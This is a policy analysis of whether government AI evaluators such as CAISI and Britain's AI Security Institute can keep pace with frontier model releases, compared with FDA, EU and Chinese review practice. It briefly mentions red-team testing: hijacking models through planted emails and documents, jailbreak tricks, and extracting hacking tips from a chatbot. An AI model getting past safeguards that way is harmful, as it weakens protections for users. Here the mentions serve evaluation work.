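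The known cases are also unrepresentative. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became news because the government visibly interfered with their release, while a review that ran alongside the developer's own tests and ended on time would have attracted little attention. Their delays of 19 and 13 days are therefore probably longer than typical. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since a developer that postponed or abandoned a model after a review might never announce it.

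If the White House maintains that it grants no permission, there may be no approval date to record. A voluntary review can end with a phone call or the developer's decision to launch, without the official's signature that completes an authorization to operate.

The government could fix much of this without revealing its tests or its threshold. After each launch, it could publish the date it received the model, the date its testing ended and the date partners got access. It could also say whether the developer changed anything because of the review. Readers could then use these dates and the public release date to calculate how long each review took, though only the developer could say how much sooner it would otherwise have launched.

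## Output records: whether government evaluators keep pace

Thirty days of early access to a model are of little use unless the government has people free to test it. In the United States, CAISI has done most of that work. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of its records use the old name. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

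### Forty evaluations and thirty models

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That is about two evaluations a month since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together put out about 1.3 main releases a month, so CAISI seems to be comfortably ahead.

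However, the two rates measure different things. CAISI's total covers tests before and after release, including tests of models still unreleased in May. CAISI does not say whether two tests of the same model, perhaps one of its hacking ability and one of its safeguards, count once or twice. An evaluation is also not a clearance, since developers take part voluntarily and can release a model whatever CAISI finds.

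The total may also leave out evaluations of Chinese models, which are CAISI's best-documented work. The announcement refers to "such evaluations" just after describing agreements with developers, and CAISI has announced no agreement with a Chinese company.

Britain counts models instead. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced ones. The institute opened in November 2023, so that is about one a month. CAISI's rate is about twice as high, but that doesn't mean it is twice as productive, because one thorough examination of a model could take more work than several narrow tests.

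### Staff, money and access

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Reported output | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 models |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million |
| Technical staff | No official figure | More than 100 |
| Early access | Agreements with five developers | Agreements with the major developers |

The British funding figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *About* page. For CAISI, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan, and puts the British institute at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding comparisons roughly agree, since both imply a British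 budget of $80 million to $90 million.

At two evaluations a month, CAISI would have $625,000 for each if it spent its whole $15 million on testing. The real figure must be lower, because CAISI also writes guidance and develops measurement methods. The British institute has a wide research programme too, so the gap in testing money could be larger or smaller than the gap in budgets. The British institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion.

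CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in August that Collin Burns had lasted four days in April and that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since. Nobody has published figures showing whether the turnover slowed testing.

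CAISI's access terms look good. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do without first having to bypass them. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part.

CAISI's results have been less visible. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately, or the developers may have chosen not to mention them.

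### How many days testers get

The best dates for measuring CAISI's pace come from models it could not test before release, so the count starts the day they came out. The four in the table are from two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

| Model | Released | Days until tests finished | Days until report | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 6, 2025 | At most 24 | – | Hacking, software, science, mathematics |
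| GLM-5.2 | Jun 16, 2026 | 22 | 31 | The same areas, plus safeguards and resistance to hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 16, 2026 | – | 7 | Hacking only |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 14, 2026 | – | 34 | Hacking |

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in the month it came out. The GLM-5.2 dates come from CAISI (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) dates the GLM-5.3 assessment to September 17.

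CAISI produced the seven-day result for Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute and labelled it preliminary (CAISI, 2026). The testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

A full evaluation takes much more work. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff installed the model on servers they rented and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running properly. They then ran nine current capability tests. They also tried to hijack the model through planted emails and documents, and gave it 30 malicious requests with and without published tricks for getting past safeguards. This work took 22 days, and the report came out nine days later.

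Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, so GLM-5.2 was the company's newest model for only 28 days after the report on it came out. That is tolerable when a single developer releases every two months.

Dates for American models are vaguer. Anthropic says only that testers worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before launch, and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 doesn't show when CAISI began work on that model. CAISI (2026) included GPT-5.5 in a comparison published on May 1, eight days after the model's public release. Either CAISI can run its standard tests in about a week or it had access to the model before release, which its agreement with OpenAI makes quite possible.

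How long a test needs to last also depends on what it finds. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, the institute's attack team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. One success shows that safeguards can fail, but it is harder to show that they hold, because a longer test might still find a way past them. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards even after the testing before launch.

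### How many teams it takes

To keep pace with releases, an institute needs both enough capacity to test every model and tests that finish quickly. An institute with one fast team can still have a long queue, and one with enough teams to start testing every model at once can still take months to produce each result.

If λ models arrive each month and each occupies one team for S months, then the number of teams must be at least

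N = λ × S

If four models are released each month and each takes 1.5 team-months to test, evaluators need six teams. The number of teams needed, N, is the length of a test divided by the interval between models, both in days. If testing starts at release, N is also the average number of releases evaluators are behind, because every model under test has been released but has not yet finished testing.

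In CAISI's published times, a narrow check took 7 days and a full evaluation took 22. The last column below uses a test length of 46 days, or 1.5 months.

| Models to test | Days between models | Teams for a 7-day test | Teams for a 22-day test | Teams for a 46-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flagships from seven developers (Segreto) | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
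| All releases from ten developers (Keenable) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A "team" here means the group CAISI used for GLM-5.2, whose size it has not disclosed. If that team was three groups of specialists working in parallel for the 22 days, the number of groups needed is three times the number of teams in the table. An institute with 100 technical staff could probably field the six teams in the middle of the table, but it is doubtful that CAISI could. If Transformer's staff ratio also applies to technical staff, CAISI has perhaps 30, and it has to write guidance as well as test models.

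These are also minimums, because models are not released at even intervals. If each of the 29 main releases since February 2025 had reached a single team on its release date and needed 22 days of testing, the team would have had just enough capacity on average. But GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out within 28 days in late 2025, and the result for GPT-5.2 would have taken 60 days. The 29 models would have waited an average of 23 days for testing to begin. Only seven results would have been ready within 30 days, the maximum period of government access under Executive Order 14409.

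With a second team, the average wait falls to less than a day and 28 of the 29 results arrive within 30 days. Each team would be idle about half the time. Evaluators need that spare capacity to be ready when three companies launch in the same fortnight, even though it looks wasteful in a budget.

**Testing fewer models fully.** In the example of four models a month, giving one the full 1.5-month test and the other three a one-week check of 0.25 months each cuts the work from 6 team-months to 2.25, which three teams can do. But evaluators might choose the wrong model for the full test. Version numbers are a poor guide, since GPT-5.6 looked like a minor update and officials held it back over its hacking ability. Checking every model quickly, then fully testing any that do surprisingly well, is safer than relying on the developer's description.

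**Automation.** Suppose one month of each 1.5-month test consists of routine runs, and software cuts those runs to a tenth of a month. Testing four models then takes 2.4 team-months, so three teams are again enough. People still have to read the results, look for errors and think up new attacks.

Automation also shifts some of the cost from salaries to computing. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In one exercise, the Kimi K3 testers let the model attack a simulated company network ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and it succeeded once. With only one or two attempts, they would probably have concluded that the model could not carry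 out the attack.

**Sharing.** If two institutes split the four models and trust each other's results, each needs three teams instead of six. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute have agreed to share research and testing, but they don't always divide the work. Both tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI found it similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the British institute found the same on its narrower tasks. But on its longer simulated attacks, the British institute put GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5. Having only one institute test the model would have saved time but missed this difference.

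Sharing also requires common test settings. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on a hacking benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24 percent on the same benchmark in the joint report on Kimi K3 six days later. This small difference could matter if a model's score were close to an official threshold.

On October 30, Japan's AI safety institute published its own tests of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026), six weeks after CAISI's assessment. Some repetition is worthwhile because it catches mistakes, but a third test of one model's hacking ability is harder to justify if other models have had none.

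### Tests wear out

Evaluators also have to replace their tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in well-known software projects. In February 2026, 18 months later, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the answer checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

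CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified in July 2026. The main reason to keep an old test is that it allows comparison with older models, but it can overstate a new model's ability. In CAISI's spring evaluation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro came within five percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The model appeared about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

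Other tests fail because they become too easy. All five models in the GLM-5.2 report scored at least 95 percent on each of the three mathematics tests, so a third of the capability tests barely distinguished the models. The simulated company network is also becoming too easy, as the best American models complete 28.5 of its 32 steps on average. PortBench still separates models well, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview has already reached 80 percent.

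Building a replacement test can take longer than the old one lasted. CAISI and Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 and released their first benchmark, DualChem, on October 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts wrote or selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

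Building the test took at most 20 months, since some of that time must have gone to setting up the project and choosing a subject. But if a test did take 20 months to build and lasted 18, evaluators would have to start on its successor two months before publishing the original.

DualChem may stay useful longer than SWE-bench Verified did. Scale keeps the questions private, so developers can't easily train on them, and the best of the roughly 30 models it tested got only about 67 percent right. But models can still improve, and if they all pass the test, it will be as uninformative as the mathematics tests are now.

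This work belongs in the capacity calculation. If an institute covers k subjects, and a test for each takes B team-months to build and stays useful for U months, then

N = λS + kB / U

Suppose the institute covers five subjects and each test takes six team-months to build. If tests stay useful for 18 months, replacing them occupies 1.7 teams full-time. If faster progress cuts that to nine months, replacement occupies 3.3 teams, even though no more models have arrived. With the six teams from the earlier example, the institute would need ten. An institute that assigns everyone to the latest model will look productive for a year or so, then find that it no longer learns much from its tests.

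### More models, more testers

CAISI's main reform in 2026 was signing agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had no announced agreement with Google DeepMind before then. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also have new terms. The new agreements should let CAISI start evaluations earlier and so reduce any delay to a release.

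Yet the agreements add models to evaluate without adding staff. Google made six of the 29 main releases, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the other 23, so covering Google alone raises the number of models by about a quarter. CAISI would need a similar increase in capacity to keep pace, and more to cover Microsoft and xAI.

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the bill's sponsors to offer. A broader draft bill would authorize $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do much the same work as now, only "a little bit better, and a little bit more". That seems right, because a third more money might pay for testing the extra models from Google but would leave little for handling several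 launches at once or developing new tests.

The May agreements also allow classified testing, so officials can use secret information about attack methods and keep dangerous findings out of public view. However, fewer people can do the testing, because each tester needs a security clearance, and outsiders cannot check the results.

Executive Order 14409 gave the classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA and other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government gains capacity if the NSA takes over the hacking tests and CAISI concentrates on biology, chemistry and safeguards, but if both test every model for hacking, it doubles the effort for perhaps a little more certainty.

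The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research and development centers assess models. These centers are nonprofit organizations that work mainly for government sponsors. The paper names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses as candidates. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, an arrangement the paper compares to FedRAMP.

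Using research centers as evaluators has one clear advantage over FedRAMP, where the vendor pays the assessor. The centers don't depend on money from AI developers, so they lose no income by reporting problems with a model. But the Defense Department sponsors several of them and wants new models within 30 days of public release. That puts some pressure on them, though less than a client who could hire another assessor would.

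The Federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but says this is manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This is convincing on capacity, since four new labs could double or triple the number of teams, but less convincing on speed. If the handover to a center and the report back took a week, a 22-day evaluation would finish on day 29 of a 30-day window, leaving officials one day to decide. The centers would also have to take specialists off other projects or compete with companies that pay far more to hire new specialists.

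Research centers would probably be more useful for building tests than for last-minute reviews, because they can build tests between launches. Carnegie Mellon researchers already developed ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that CAISI used for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### The order to stop publishing

Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Amrith Ramkumar first reported this in the Wall Street Journal on June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. On June 26, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross about the reports and asked him to let CAISI publish where possible.

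So the halt dates from early June at the latest, and the July article repeated older news. The evidence for the halt is strong but indirect. Budd and Khanna both cite press reports, not a written order, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

CAISI is still publishing, but it has released no new report on an American model. NIST lists its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all published between July and September, and later guidance on incidents and on measuring how much AI helps its users. The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna complained that they no longer cover propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI plan to study both.

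CAISI rarely published reports on American models even before the June instruction stopped it from doing so. NIST's list includes only one pre-release test, conducted jointly with the British institute before CAISI got its present mission in June 2025. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the public had seen only a handful.

It still damages the record of how well evaluators keep pace. All four models in the table of testing times are Chinese, and they may be unusual because CAISI had to wait for their release and then had no developer's launch date to meet. For American models, outsiders now depend mostly on what developers and the British institute choose to report. Developers have little reason to mention that officials had only a few days to test or ran out of time.

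CAISI's last public total of completed evaluations also dates from May 5. Since then, it has added three developers, a director has left, and the companies it tests have released ten more main models. Without a newer total, nobody outside government can tell whether CAISI still completes two evaluations a month.

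## Comparisons: review times at other regulators

Like CAISI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had more products to review than it had staff for. In the 1980s, it usually took more than two years to approve a new drug, and critics complained that patients were waiting too long for treatments the agency would eventually approve. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies would pay for more reviewers and the FDA would work to deadlines.

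### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The fee for submitting a new drug with clinical data rose from $100,000 in fiscal 1993 to $573,500 in 2004, according to *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004). Companies also pay yearly fees for their factories and for products already on sale.

In return, FDA promised to review and act on 90 percent of applications within six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant advance over existing treatments, and within 12 months for standard ones, later cut to 10. Congress has to renew the law every five years, so if FDA missed its targets, it could lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

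According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), FDA could collect the fees only if it also kept spending as much of its own budget on drug reviews as before, adjusted for inflation. The fees therefore added to public funding instead of replacing it. Between fiscal 1993 and 2001, the staff assigned to these reviews grew from about 1,300 to 2,300.

Approvals became much faster, as the medians from Berndt and colleagues show.

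| Period | Median months from application to approval |
|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | 27.1 |
| 1987–1992 | 23.8 |
| 1992–1997, first fee law | 15.2 |
| 1997–2002, second fee law | 12.3 |

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the law to 12.9 months over the next 20 years and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022.

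The law explains only part of this drop, because approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year. Berndt and colleagues used data on 662 approved drugs to estimate what would have happened without the law, adjusting for the type of drug, its priority and the company's home country. On the old trend, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002, but they fell to 14.2. The law therefore accounts for about six of the ten months saved, and most of its effect came in the first five years.

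That estimate assumes the old trend would have continued. It also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the deadlines, because they were introduced together. Another study, reported in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), compared the histories of 843 drugs with the number of FDA reviewers at the time. The headline is compatible with Berndt's finding if extra staff made the reviews faster. In that case, the law helped by paying for the staff, and the same money from taxpayers might have worked just as well.

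FDA had promised to review applications quickly, but a quick review did not always end in approval. FDA could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of remaining problems, which the company had to answer before another round of review began. Of the standard drugs FDA eventually approved under the first law, only 14 percent were approved within 12 months.

More applications needed extra review rounds as the deadlines tightened. GAO found that FDA approved 54 percent of standard applications in the first round in 1998 but 37 percent in 2001. For standard drugs with new active ingredients, the median approval time rose from about 13 months to 20. Both FDA and the industry acknowledged that the deadlines were adding rounds.

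FDA sped up drug reviews partly by drawing resources from its other work. Between fiscal 1992 and 2000, the number of staff doing that other work fell from 7,736 to 6,571, partly because FDA had to protect its spending on drug reviews and partly because Congress did not fund pay raises. FDA inspected fewer makers of medical devices. Some drug reviewers skipped training to meet their targets, and turnover was high.

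A similar fee could nearly double CAISI's regular funding of $10 million a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together put out about 16 main releases a year, which would bring in about $9 million at FDA's 2004 rate. A fixed fee paid to a government agency would also avoid the conflict of interest that critics see in FedRAMP's vendor-paid assessors.

But drug companies pay review fees because they can't sell a new drug without approval. A developer can simply decline the American review of frontier models, and a large fee would give it another reason to do so. Congress would probably have to make the review mandatory, or charge developers whether or not they took part. The government would also have to use the money to hire people who can test AI systems, and they are scarce. Even then, drug deadlines would be far too slow for AI, because OpenAI makes about three main releases in the six months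 the FDA allows for reviewing a priority drug.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008, a study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. The agency said within a day that it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the differences between the agency's data and the study's were not small. He added that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

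Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which covered 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first tested whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely FDA was to approve a drug that was still pending.

After the law, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six, the deadline month, as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight. There was no such peak before the law. When FDA's target for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals began to bunch in month 10 as well. This is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching.

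The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds for deadline approvals, relative to others |
|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.27 times |
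| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| Maker discontinues a dosage form | 1.54 times (not statistically significant) |

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also disputed the 2008 study.

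The withdrawal result looks fragile. GAO calculated that companies withdrew 3.47 percent of the drugs approved in the law's first eight years. At that rate, a sample of 337 would contain only about a dozen withdrawals, so reclassifying two or three drugs could change the result a lot. GAO's own comparison also depended on which years it compared. The withdrawal rate more than tripled from drugs approved in 1993–1996 to those approved in 1997–2000, but barely rose from the eight years before the law to the eight years after it.

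Regulators also seem to rush without a legal deadline. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of drug approvals come in December, more than double the average for other months, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute. Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, the study it summarizes, found significantly more hospitalizations and deaths associated with drugs approved just before the end of a month, a major holiday or the year. This study is also observational, but it makes the worry about deadlines harder to dismiss. Deadlines clearly change when reviewers decide, and it is plausible but unproven that they also make the decisions worse.

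Unlike the drug law, which came with extra staff, the 30-day window for reviewing frontier models only sets a deadline. Testers who run out of time may report finding nothing serious when a few more days would have revealed a serious problem. Allowing extensions for a stated reason would reduce that risk, though developers would want a limit on them.

Mistakes are easier to reverse for some AI models than for drugs. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order, whereas a dangerous drug may harm patients for years before anyone notices. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on, other people can keep running their copies even if the government orders a shutdown.

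Repeating Carpenter's study with AI models would take 21 years, the time needed to collect 337 models at 16 main releases a year.

### Two clocks for medical devices

The FDA measures its reviews of medical devices in "FDA days", which its *Performance Report to Congress* defines as the calendar days on which an accepted application is under review at the agency. The count excludes time the maker spends answering questions. If the FDA rejects the first version of an application as incomplete, the count starts only when the maker supplies what was missing. That happened to nine of the 74 applications for high-risk devices in fiscal 2023.

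FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications for high-risk devices within 180 FDA days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel. In each of fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, it met the 180-day deadline for 97 to 99 percent of applications that didn't go to a panel, according to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

Total time is much longer. In the first half of 2026, high-risk devices took about 599 days on average to get approved, against a goal of 285 days, according to figures from the financial firm BTIG reported by MedTech Dive. Devices on the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on the market, took about 156 days. Both averages were longer than in 2025.

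BTIG's averages may not cover the same cases as the official goals, but FDA's own results support the same conclusion. For applications received in fiscal 2024, the agency had met 14 of its review goals by September 2025 and missed one, the goal for total time on 510(k) devices. For fiscal 2023, it met 15 and missed only the goal for total time on high-risk devices.

Device reviews also cluster near their target date. FDA aims to give makers of high-risk devices substantive feedback within 90 FDA days. In fiscal 2023, at least 60 percent of that feedback came between day 86 and day 90. Reviewers may need nearly all of that time, or they may pace their work to the target. If they are pacing their work, a shorter target would have little downside.

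The most useful idea here for AI is the "shared outcome goal", which makes FDA and the device industry jointly responsible for total time. Neither can claim success by passing the file to the other. A version for FedRAMP could cover the time from the start of a vendor's preparation to certification, which nobody now measures. Applying the idea to frontier models before release would be harder, because it is unclear when the clock should start. A device maker submits a finished design, but an AI developer may still be training the model or changing its safeguards when the government starts testing.

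### Approving changes in advance

The maker of an AI device can improve it after approval by retraining it on new data. Normally, significant changes need another submission to FDA, and the total wait for a 510(k) device now averages five months. The predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid the new submission and the wait.

The maker submits the plan along with the original application. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, it has three parts:

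- a description of the changes the maker may make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any update that fits the description and passes the tests. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains that older approval methods assume a device stays the same throughout its life.

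One example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update that Fibresolve's maker carried out under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

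Few devices have these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7 percent. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. These figures show how many makers had permission to update, but not how many used it or how much time they saved. At the current average, a maker that would otherwise need a new 510(k) review could save about 156 days per update, minus the time its own tests take.

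A change control plan, unlike FedRAMP's change notices, includes a test of how well the product works. An agency could include a similar test in its contracts. The department that processes benefits claims, for example, could give its vendor a private set of past claims and a minimum score, and accept any new model that met that score. The vendor could run the test on the day of release, and staff might have the model that week.

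That depends on whether the agency can define a good answer. It can for Fibresolve, which performs one task, because doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had the disease. A general assistant has thousands of uses, so a model could pass the claims test while getting worse at something nobody thought to check. The agency would also have to replace the pass marks regularly, since AI tests can stop being useful within 18 months.

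The idea is less suited to reviewing models before public release. A plan could cover a faster version of an existing model or a stricter filter, because the developer can roughly predict their effects, but it could hardly cover a new generation of models, whose unexpected abilities are the reason for the review.

### The EU: notification and assessment

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model differently from a product that uses one. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm CMS. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria. The developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval, so the notification itself does not delay a release.

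Under EU rules, high-risk AI systems must be assessed against detailed requirements before they go on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them.

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring or credit software | December 2, 2027 |
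| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices or machinery | August 2, 2028 |

The EU was not ready to run the process. The law firm Cobalt reports that the technical standards, guidelines and assessment system were all unfinished, and CMS adds that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had worked toward a date that no longer applied.

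The postponement for stand-alone systems lasts 16 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would put out about 21 main releases in that time at their recent pace. The new duties will apply later to hiring software built on those models, but the postponement doesn't delay the models themselves. The National Law Review nevertheless warns companies not to read the amendment as a broad pause in regulation.

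Europe has no review times to compare with FDA's, because the main assessments haven't started. Europe's delay shows that a government can miss its own deadline before it receives any applications. Similarly, FedRAMP 20x opened about a year later than first forecast. If an American law required assessments of frontier models, the tests would have to be finished and the assessors trained before its start date. Otherwise, the government would have to either postpone the requirement or let applications queue.

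Notification would be much easier to copy. It needs few staff and would give officials a date for every powerful model, including those whose developers decline a voluntary review. But officials would learn only that a model exists, and somebody would still have to test it.

### China: filing before launch

China requires generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to pass a government check before they open to the public. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, describes two procedures. A company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must complete a security assessment and a full filing. A company whose product simply calls a model that has already been filed needs only a registration.

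In China, companies submit first to their local internet regulator. Registrations stay there, while full filings go on to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) estimates that a full filing takes three to six months.

Beijing's city government reports shorter times. At a press conference in February 2026, officials said one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, 216 models had completed filing in the city.

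The two estimates may not conflict, since Beijing may be faster than other places or its count may cover only the local stage. The city was also reporting on its own performance and did not say when its count starts. OpenAI takes about two months between main releases, so a developer on that schedule would be about one release behind if every new model needed a full two-month filing, and two behind at the old average of four months.

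The number of services that complete filing is easier to establish. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services did so in 2025, bringing the total to 748. AppInChina put the total at 988 by June 30, 2026. That works out to about 37 services a month in 2025 and 40 a month in the first half of 2026. The monthly pace was uneven, with only 48 services completing filing in January and February combined, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

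Forty a month is about 30 times the rate at which the three American developers put out main releases. But most of these services are probably not frontier models, and the checks have a different purpose, so the figure doesn't show that China has solved the problem of keeping pace. The national safety standard that supports the filings is aimed primarily at services that can shape public opinion, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Checking what a chatbot will say is different from testing whether a model can break into a company's network.

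The totals leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting, and they don't show whether a developer must file again for each new version. A company can't legally open its service to the public while its filing is stalled, so a slow review has much the same effect as a refusal.

China's lighter procedure for products built on a filed model would be easier for the United States to adopt. By June 2026, 598 applications or functions had used it. If CAISI tested a model once, agencies could accept that result for every product that used the model unchanged, as they reuse a FedRAMP certification. They would still have to check whether a product removes the model's safeguards or connects it to sensitive systems.

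One-on-one guidance could help too, but it takes up reviewers' time. FDA meets companies while they are developing a drug, and its staff told GAO that one comprehensive meeting takes 125 to 545 hours of work, mostly in preparation. The upper figure is nearly 14 weeks of full-time work for one reviewer. FDA could spread such work across 2,300 people, but at CAISI it would leave less time for testing models.
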